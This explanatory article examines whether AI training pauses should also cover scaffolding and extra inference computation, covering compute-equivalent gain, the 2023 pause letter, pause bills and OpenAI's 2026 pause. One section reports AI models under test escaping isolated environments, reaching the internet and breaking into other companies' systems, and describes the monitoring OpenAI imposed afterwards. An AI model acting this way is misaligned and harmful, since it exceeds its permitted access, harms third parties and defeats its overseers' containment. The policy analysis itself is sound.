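# Whether pauses on AI training should cover inference-time augmentation and agent scaffolding

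## Training pauses and the changes that come after training

A pause on AI training is a voluntary or compulsory halt to making new AI models above a stated level of size or power. The best-known call for one is an open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Such proposals usually do not restrict existing models, but people can make an existing model considerably more capable without further training. They can spend more computation on each task, have the model criticise and retry its own work, run several copies together, or connect it to software that supplies tools and memory. Inference-time augmentation is a general name for these methods. Supporters of a pause disagree about whether it should cover these methods, and opponents can cite them as a reason to doubt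 that a pause would work.

### Weights, scaffolds and agents

A modern language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of one connection in the network, and training sets these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written for governments, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, either with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Post-training needs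 less computation but also changes the weights.

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests, with weights that no longer change. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. A developer can instead publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall such a model after release, and its users can run it without monitoring. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed models.

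Suppose the treasurer of a sports club has a file of 400 members and wants a small program that lists everyone whose subscription has lapsed. She describes the file to a bare model, which writes the program in one pass. The model cannot open the file, so its program reads the dates as month-first, but the club writes them day-first. Half the list is wrong, and the treasurer has to notice this, work out why, and type a better request.

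The same model, with the same weights, can also run inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model its prompts, runs its tool calls, stores its notes and controls when it tries again. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of available commands. The model first outputs a command to open the file. The scaffold runs the command and pastes the first few rows into the next prompt, so the model has the day-first dates in front of it when it writes the program. The scaffold runs the program, which crashes on twelve rows where somebody typed "paid cash" in the date column. The scaffold then adds the error message to the next prompt. In a self-reflective agent, the scaffold also has the model write a short account of what went wrong and includes it in the prompt for the next attempt. Eventually the program handles all 400 rows and the scaffold returns the list.

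A model in a loop like this, taking many steps towards a goal and acting through tools, is an agent. This agent might call the model ten times, compared with once in the treasurer's first attempt, and each prompt would be longer. The computation therefore costs more, but the model's weights don't change.

The boundary between training and use is less clear than the example suggests. "Reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which takes extra computation at inference, but developers first had to train them to do it well. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, note that extra inference did little for earlier models and that reinforcement learning made it effective. The terminology is also imprecise. Bengio and colleagues at one point list extra computation at the time of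 use among "post-training" techniques, although it does not change the weights. The distinction that matters for a pause on training is whether the weights change.

Whether a training pause covers changes made after training matters more than it did in 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger, though larger training runs still help.

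### Compute-equivalent gain

When a scaffold raises a model's score by ten percentage points on a mathematics test, the gain is hard to compare with a ten-point rise on a programming test, and neither figure helps a regulator much if the rule is about training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common measure called the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training computation it would have taken to get the same improvement.

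Training computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40% on some test, and the same model in a scaffold scores 55%. Without the scaffold, the model from the same family that scores 55% took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain on that test is the second training figure divided by the first, or 5. This calculation assumes that the developers wasted no computation in training either model.

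Google's PaLM family of language models provides a real example of this. Chain-of-thought prompting, which shows a model worked examples so that it reasons step by step, raised the score of the 62-billion-weight PaLM model on a set of mathematical word problems without any retraining. The improvement was larger than that from moving up to the 540-billion-weight version. Google had trained both models on the same amount of text, so training computation rose in line with size, and the gain from prompting was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training computation. Prompting also made the answers up to ten times as long.

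Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed produced gains above 5, and some produced gains above 20. The survey covered several kinds of fine-tuning as well as inference-time augmentation, but even so, the one-off cost was typically under 1% of the cost of pre-training. The techniques raised the cost of inference by anywhere from nothing to a factor of 100 or more.

Davidson and colleagues based these numbers on other researchers' published results and ran no experiments themselves. They often could establish only a lower bound, and they say they have little confidence in any single estimate. When they repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with newer models, the gains were smaller. Gains also vary by test. Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, showed a gain above 20 on arithmetic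 and factual questions but none on translation, even with the translation system. More training tends to help on all kinds of tasks, so a gain of 5 on one test does not make a model equal overall to one with five times the training. The measure also cannot be applied to tasks that a bare model cannot do however well its developers trained it. For example, running a chemistry experiment requires an agent connected to laboratory equipment.

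### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dated its open letter eight days later. By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The number of signatories later passed 30,000.

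*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree to pause. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance.

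The signatories wrote that their proposal "does not mean a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models. They said research should turn to making existing systems more accurate, safe, transparent and robust. About a week later, the institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not proposing to stop the use of systems already on the market.

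The text not only leaves augmentation out of the pause but in effect encourages some of it. The signatories list accuracy among the things to work on, and a scaffold that makes a model test its program before handing it over makes an existing system more accurate. They were clearly thinking of reliability rather than autonomous agents, but the text does not separate the two, and both use the same loop of acting, checking and retrying.

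The comparison with GPT-4 was also imprecise. The letter referred to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the FAQ also referred to "larger" models. Asked what the comparison meant, the institute answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. In practice, this replaced a standard based on capability with one based on training computation. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so outsiders could not have placed the threshold exactly. The substitution looked harmless in early 2023 because the models with the most training were generally the most capable. But augmentation can make a system more capable without adding to its training computation, so a system can stay below the threshold and still be more powerful than GPT-4.

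In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute cited hearings in the US Congress and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law as developments that followed the pause letter.

### Why training was the target

The institute explained that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors". Few organisations could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, since computation alone for GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million. The cost of developing a leading system from scratch has since risen to hundreds of millions of dollars.

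Training on this scale is also hard to hide. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* says that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, are the easiest kind of dangerous AI to regulate, because making one takes huge collections of chips in data centres the size of football fields. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes a fuller case. Frontier training requires computation, and the amount it uses has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Inspectors can detect large clusters of chips and measure their capabilities. Because chips are physical, a government can withhold them, but it cannot withhold an algorithm that is already public. The supply of chips is also concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced ones.

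A pause on training can also take effect before the model exists. A developer can notify a government before a large run begins, and the company renting out the chips can check the notice before granting access, which is roughly the scheme the board describes. Stopping a model at that stage is far easier than retrieving it later, and an open-weight model cannot be retrieved once its weights are released. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) still aims its "Compute Pause Button" at large training runs, which it would prevent by restricting access to computing resources.

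Augmentation has almost none of these features. A scaffold is ordinary software that one programmer can write, and as Goemans and colleagues point out, it spreads freely once the method is known. Inference can be split among many sites, whereas training benefits from having its chips in one place. Large-scale inference still needs many chips, and the UN board thinks it is possible, or soon will be, to verify how an operator divides them between training and inference. But a single user with a clever scaffold does not need that many chips.

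The problem arose almost immediately. *Reflexion*, the first well-known self-reflective agent, appeared as a preprint in the same month as the letter. AutoGPT, a free program that had GPT-4 work through its own list of sub-tasks, came out on 30 March, one day before the institute's FAQ, and in April it was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Neither Reflexion nor AutoGPT involved a training run of the kind the signatories wanted to stop.

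AutoGPT often got stuck in loops, lost track of what it had done and ran up large bills, so a defender of the letter could fairly have said that the model still mattered most. That view has serious support today. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, acknowledge that many of the most impressive agents have run on models at or near the frontier, which would make the model the main point of control. They reply that as less advanced systems improve, more people can reach dangerous capabilities, even if the best models remain the most capable. A pause further weakens the objection because it leaves existing frontier models in place for anyone with access to augment.

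### What it can mean to cover augmentation

"Covering" augmentation could mean any of three policies, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others. Suppose a pause forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a laboratory plans to train a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that a freely available scaffold gives models of that family a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on programming.

A regulator could count the scaffold when deciding which models the pause covers. Five times 4 × 10^24 is 2 × 10^25, which is over the limit, so the laboratory may not train the model. The rule would still govern training and apply to the same few companies. But the scaffold's effect is hard to measure. It might add nothing on other tasks, so the result depends on which tasks the regulator picks, and somebody may publish a better scaffold soon after the decision. Davidson and colleagues therefore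 suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of capability that looks dangerous today. Counting the scaffold also doesn't restrict existing models unless the pause extends to their use.

Limits on how people run models would cover changes that come after training. A rule might cap the computation an operator may spend on one task, the number of copies that may work together, or the time an agent may act without a person checking. It would bind the companies that serve models and rent out chips, and possibly their customers. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explains that this is a bigger step than it looks because thresholds on training regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that includes inference depends on how someone uses the object. Enforcing such a rule would require monitoring how people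 use models. Goemans and colleagues discuss monitoring by cloud providers but concede that nobody has studied its legal, commercial and technical feasibility in depth. Even if it were feasible, it would miss an open-weight model running on its owner's own machines.

The third policy is to limit scaffold development by restricting who may build scaffolds, publish them or do research on them. It would apply to programmers, most of whom have never trained a model and many of whom work alone. In a milder version, Goemans and colleagues would have the makers of unusually capable systems test them and add safeguards, much as model developers do now, though they admit that those makers are hard to identify. A strict version would also make it harder to count scaffolding when measuring a model's capabilities, because an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do with the best available scaffold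 has to build that scaffold or get it from someone who has.

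## What pause proposals and actual pauses have covered

The 2023 letter defined its pause by comparison with GPT-4, but the main proposals since then have used numerical thresholds. Two of the most detailed, a draft international agreement of November 2025 and a bill that reached the US Congress in September 2026, both base their thresholds on training compute, but the thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

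Two open-weight models from OpenAI illustrate what these rules cover. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the smaller gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10^23. A limit on training compute can stop a company from training a new model of either size, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the weights OpenAI has already released, perhaps inside a scaffold.

### Two lines on training compute

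The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The draft also sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, so that developers can't improve an existing model with a very large run of reinforcement learning. The halt might last for decades.

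Under the draft, people could keep using existing models. Inspectors would check whether large groups of chips were running those models or training new ones. The draft allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but it restricts research into better algorithms because these would let developers get more capability out of the training runs that remain legal.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the training limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit set too high would do enormous harm. They acknowledge that many near-frontier models of 2025 are only slightly above it, including gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP). Training a replacement for gpt-oss-120b would take five times the compute allowed. But by the estimate they use, the training compute needed for a given capability has been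 falling about threefold each year. At that rate, developers could train a model as good as gpt-oss-120b within the limit about a year and a half after the original, unless the research restrictions slowed them down.

The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would permanently ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" abilities, and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The sponsors' early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

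According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the pause in the House version, H.R. 10538, would apply to advanced systems, generally those whose training took at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year. Because integer operations count, a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by switching number formats. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. The Senate version is S. 5493, and neither has become law.

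Casar told reporters at the launch that the bill would not shut down AI in general, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). After the pause, companies would have to file plans with the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The department could, however, order a dangerous system to go offline or shut down. This power applies to how people use models, regardless of how much training went into them.

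Both gpt-oss models fall below the bill's threshold, since gpt-oss-120b used half of 10^25 FLOP. The company that the MIRI draft would stop could therefore train its replacement model during the bill's pause. The bill's threshold is higher partly because Sanders and Casar also propose a separate ban on dangerous abilities, which lets them aim the pause at the largest developers. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before anybody has a dangerous model, so they have to guess low when they set their threshold.

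The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, and the Trump administration has rejected mandatory licensing of new models. Casar has since suggested that the next Congress prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI). Whether such a ban applied would depend on what people do with a model, so it could cover an agent running on old weights if the agent's job was to build the next model.

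### Whether "modify" covers a scaffold

Some models above 10^25 FLOP are already on the market, and the pause's effect on them depends more on what "modify" means than on the compute threshold. A company could keep selling access to such a model during the pause. If "modify" only means changing the weights, the company could also keep improving its product by giving the model new tools, a better memory and more attempts at each task. If the word also covers the scaffold, the company would have to freeze the whole product when the pause began.

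The wide reading has some support. The list of banned activities already includes fine-tuning, so "modify" presumably covers something more. The pause also applies to "systems", a word people often use for a model together with the software around it. The sponsors' September summary described superintelligence as a system that has certain capabilities or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them, and adding a scaffold is about the easiest way to modify a system.

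On the other hand, the bill identifies a covered system by the computation used to train it, which a scaffold doesn't change. Courts often interpret a general word in a list by the words around it, and "modify" appears alongside training and fine-tuning, both of which change the weights. If "modify" covered only changes to the weights, it would still have a purpose, because a developer can change weights without training, for example by averaging two models or deleting part of a network. American courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and this bill has prison terms of up to 20 years.

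Unless the bill defines the word, the narrow reading seems more likely to prevail. It is also more workable, because the wide reading would cover every customer who connects a model to a new tool, as well as the handful of companies that train the models. The wide reading could also make existing models less safe. If a company discovered during the pause that its released model helps people with a dangerous task, it could not fine-tune the model to refuse, and under the wide reading it could not put a filter around the model either. A legislature that wants to freeze scaffolds should name them and include an exception for safety fixes.

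The ban on precursor abilities could also cover a scaffolded system, because it applies to what a system can do. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, argues that current models, as the sponsors describe them, would fall under this ban, in which case the 10^25 threshold would make little difference to those models.

### A limit on hardware

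In March 2026 Sanders introduced a different kind of pause in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill (S. 4214) would stop the construction of new AI data centres and the upgrading of existing ones, but it contains no limit on training. The moratorium would end only when Congress had expressly lifted it and had passed laws on a long list of subjects, including federal approval of AI products before release, protection of workers from displacement, and the effect of data centres on electricity bills.

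The bill treats training and inference alike. It defines an AI data centre as a site used for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale. A site also counts, regardless of what it runs, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling. The bill would also require the government to block exports of computing hardware for training or deploying models at scale in any country without comparable laws.

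This makes the bill the only one of the three proposals that would directly slow the growth of large-scale inference. An agent that calls its model a thousand times per task needs chips to run on, and the moratorium would more or less stop the supply of chips in American data centres from growing. Companies would have to choose between using those chips to train the next model and using them to get more out of the current one.

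But the bill would leave that choice to the companies. A developer could use all its chips for one training run without breaking any rule. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water use, emissions, noise and jobs, among other things, but these wouldn't show how the site divides its computation between training and inference. A moratorium on construction also does little to limit augmentation that needs few or no extra chips. Developers could still legally improve their scaffolds, and a home computer running gpt-oss-20b is far too small to count as a data centre.

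### What OpenAI paused in 2026

The only recent pauses have been voluntary. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its work that summer after models it was testing broke into another company's systems. It also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability under OpenAI's safety rules.

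OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that date. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence that the largest run would be safe. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

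This was mostly a training pause. But reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, because the model attempts each task many times, often with tools, and a developer that stops the training also stops those attempts.

OpenAI's pause also went beyond training. Immediately after the incident, it halted frontier-model inference in its research clusters wherever the model could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Inference that only produced text answers could apparently continue. OpenAI restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Many jobs involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August because they did not yet meet the new security standard.

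The rules that replaced the halt also depend on whether the model uses tools. Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored reinforcement learning and its staff's use of frontier models, and did not monitor every run with tools. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It estimated that monitoring would take roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, which is substantial but hardly prohibitive for a company of its size.

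The monitoring can also lead staff to pause a single run. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. For its stronger models, OpenAI requires this monitoring in evaluations with tools as well as in reinforcement learning, so such a pause can stop a test of a finished model.

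OpenAI thus did several things that sound impractical in a law: it told tool-using runs from other runs, stopped one kind and allowed the other, and readmitted jobs one at a time. It could do this because it owned the clusters and knew what was running on them. A government would have to get that information from companies that might not want to give it, and for a downloaded model there may be nobody to ask.

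### Would a training-only pause have prevented the test incidents?

MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes incidents at three developers. OpenAI disclosed in late July that models under test had left an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It later acknowledged access to four other services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models, running in outside firms' test environments, got into the real systems of three organisations. At Meta, an error in a test setup gave a model internet access, and the model hacked another company.

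A training pause would have prevented all of these incidents if it had begun early enough to stop the models involved from being trained. One that began on 1 July 2026 would have come too late, because the models already existed and testing them is not training.

The American bill might have done a little better than a pure training pause, because it would also bar the deployment of unreleased systems. But a test in an isolated environment may not count as deployment, since its usual purpose is to find out whether the model is fit to deploy. A rule that did forbid such tests would deprive developers and regulators of their main way of learning what a model can do.

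Opponents of a pause can reasonably say that these were security failures and that the remedy is better isolation and monitoring. The Meta case fits this description well. Sanders's office argues instead that companies that can't contain their current models should not be making more powerful ones. This is a respectable argument for stopping training, but it does not address existing models, which a training-only pause would leave in use.

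Scher and colleagues wrote that governments must control inference as well as training once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when run, or one that can substantially automate AI development. They focused on training because they hoped to stop before that point, and because controls on inference would be more invasive. None of the 2026 incidents was a catastrophe, but the automation of AI research may be closer to meeting their condition. Reason reports that in November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research and development. So by the draft's own standard, the case for leaving inference alone looks weaker now than when MIRI published the draft.

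### The two gpt-oss models under each rule

The table applies each rule to the two models. The last two columns cover both models because no rule treats their released weights differently.

| Rule | Train a new gpt-oss-120b | Train a new gpt-oss-20b | Run released weights, bare | Run released weights in an agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Prohibited (five times the limit) | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Allowed | Allowed |
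| Pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Allowed (half the limit) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, though the separate ban on precursor abilities might apply |
| Data center moratorium bill | Allowed on existing hardware | Allowed on existing hardware | Allowed on existing hardware | Allowed on existing hardware |
| OpenAI's own pauses | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

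The limits on computation and hardware in the table apply the same way to a model with or without a scaffold. Only the ban on precursor abilities might apply differently. OpenAI's halt on inference with tools makes no difference in the table because it applied to frontier models in the company's own clusters. If it had covered the gpt-oss models, the agent would have had to stop, but the bare model could have kept running.

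Fine-tuning is a separate matter because it changes the weights. The American pause would not prevent anyone from fine-tuning either gpt-oss model, since both are below its threshold. The MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply, but it is fairly high. The improvements in Davidson and colleagues' survey typically took less than 1% of pre-training compute. At that rate, improving gpt-oss-120b would take less than 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is half the limit.

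If a regulator counted the best available scaffold towards the compute limit, a compute-equivalent gain of 2 would bring gpt-oss-120b up to the American limit of 10^25 FLOP. The smaller gpt-oss-20b would need a gain of about 18, near the top of the range Davidson and colleagues reported. Under the MIRI draft, a gain of 1.8 would move a new gpt-oss-20b from the monitored range to the prohibited one. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed exceeded that gain on at least one test, so the prohibition would in practice start well below 10^24 FLOP. Copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded would stay legal to run either way.

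## How extra computation at inference raises performance, and where it stops

Someone who has downloaded gpt-oss-20b can use a hundred times as much computation on every task in two basic ways. The model can reason for longer within one attempt, or it can make many separate attempts and a person or program can choose among the results. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call longer reasoning "sequential scaling" and repeated attempts "parallel scaling".

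### Longer reasoning in one attempt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is. A model that has to answer a long sum immediately can therefore use very little computation. If it writes out the intermediate steps first, it does more computation in total and can use earlier results in later steps. It may also detect a mistake and start again.

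The returns diminish quickly. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens raises a score from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% would take 100,000 tokens and reaching 70% would take a million.

How long the gains last depends on the task and the model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave frontier models ten to a thousand times the usual token budgets. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on research mathematics, command-line work and a broad test of expert knowledge, but rose less on some other tests. Newer models usually reached higher scores at the largest budgets.

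McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. Splitting the tokens worked best on plain question-answering and worst on tasks such as repairing software, presumably because each new attempt discards earlier work.

### Many attempts

Suppose the sports club's treasurer has a weak model that writes a correct program only once in twenty attempts, and she asks it for fifty programs. Call the chance of success in one attempt p, so the chance of failure is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

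1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers call this quantity pass@k. With p = 0.05 and k = 50, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^50, or about 0.077, so the treasurer has about a 92% chance of getting at least one correct program. Ten attempts would give her about a 40% chance, and a hundred over 99%.

The formula applies to a single problem, and using it with an average p can be badly misleading. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a test on any attempt, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average p is still 0.05, but with fifty attempts at each problem it solves only about 50% of the test, and further attempts add almost nothing.

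Real tests show a milder version of this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied small models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, repeated attempts improved results as fast as the formula predicts. The average across all problems improved much more slowly because the chance of success on a few was close to zero. After many attempts, nearly all the remaining gain comes from these hardest problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore concentrate their test runs on these problems when forecasting what thousands of attempts would achieve.

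Even so, the gains can be large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, repair faults in real software. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price.

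Brown and colleagues raised the share of competitive programming problems solved by Gemma-2B, a small model, from 0.02% to 7.1% by giving it 10,000 attempts at each problem. But the Pythia models, an older open-weight family, solved none of the same problems with as many attempts. If a model has a one in ten million chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 10,000 attempts give it a 0.1% chance of solving it at least once.

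### Choosing among the attempts

On average, two or three of the treasurer's fifty programs are correct. If she can't tell which and picks one at random, her chance of a correct program is 5%, the same as with one attempt. To get the 92% she needs a verifier, a check that determines whether an output is correct. Formal mathematics has an excellent one in the proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, so any rise in pass@k there means more theorems proved.

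Without a good verifier, most of the gain from extra attempts is lost. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer mathematics word problems and increased the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with their best method for picking an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports the same problem in newer models. Going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the share of hard geometry problems with at least one correct answer from 60% to 69%, but accuracy with a selector trained to pick the answer stayed at about 38%.

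Many verifiers are useful but imperfect. The treasurer might test each program on ten members whose status she already knows. Suppose 5% of the programs are correct, and another 2% are wrong but happen to get those ten members right. Then 7% of the programs pass, and about 71% of those are correct. More attempts make it nearly certain that at least one program will pass, but the chance that a passing program is correct stays at about 71%.

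In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on programming tests. They took programs that had passed a short set of checks and ran them through a much longer one. Programs from weaker models were more likely to fail the longer set. As a result, many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues also deducted points for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It can be zero if the penalty for a wrong program is larger than the reward for a correct one.

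The performance ceiling depends on the verifier as well as the model, so anyone who writes more thorough tests can raise it without any training. A programmer can add test cases, but there is no equivalent for checking a business plan or a medical opinion.

### Why voting helps less than it should

Without a verifier, people often run a model several times and take the most common answer. If the attempts were independent and each was right more than half the time, the majority would almost certainly be right given enough attempts. But errors from misinterpreting a question tend to recur across a model's attempts, so more attempts may not correct the majority answer.

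A standard formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of two attempts, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together, N attempts are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between two attempts by the same small model at rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, thirty attempts are equivalent to about 1.1.

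Polling different models helps only somewhat. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test in which 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

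*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) appears to contradict this, but its evidence doesn't support its conclusion. It reports negative correlations between repeated attempts at olympiad-level mathematics, and concludes that more varied prompts have nothing left to improve. The paper's estimator gives −1/(N − 1) for any mix of right and wrong answers across N attempts, which is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three.

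The competition scores in the same paper are more useful because they compare the two gpt-oss models directly. Each model had one chip and five hours for 50 problems, and chose its answers by vote. With eight attempts per problem, gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 correct answers and gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0. With 32 attempts, gpt-oss-20b scored only 26 because the time limit left less time for each attempt. More chips could have prevented that drop, so it doesn't show that extra attempts lower scores by themselves.

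None of the alternative prompts that Nitarach tried reliably improved on the score of 39.3. A good verifier would have helped more, because according to the competition's organisers, 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b included a correct answer to about 45.5 of the 50 problems, and 100 attempts included one to about 49.

### The exchange rate with training

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much extra inference computation is needed to replace a given amount of training computation. They did this for the research group Epoch AI, using published results on language, programming, mathematics and board games, and expressed their estimates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

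On most language tasks, they expected that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute could make up for about one order of magnitude less training compute. They excluded tasks that depend on specific facts, since extra reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. For tasks that break down into steps, two to three orders of magnitude of inference could replace about two of training. Where checking an answer takes little compute and many attempts can run in parallel, five or six orders of magnitude of inference could replace three or four of training.

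This last estimate is the most alarming for a pause, but also the least reliable. It comes mainly from AlphaCode, an early programming system, and Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated over twice the range of their data to get it. They said they had low confidence in the result, and similar data from mathematics levelled off. Inference compute also replaced much less training compute when AlphaCode could submit only ten of its attempts for checking. In that case, it replaced at most one order of magnitude of training compute, which took about 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

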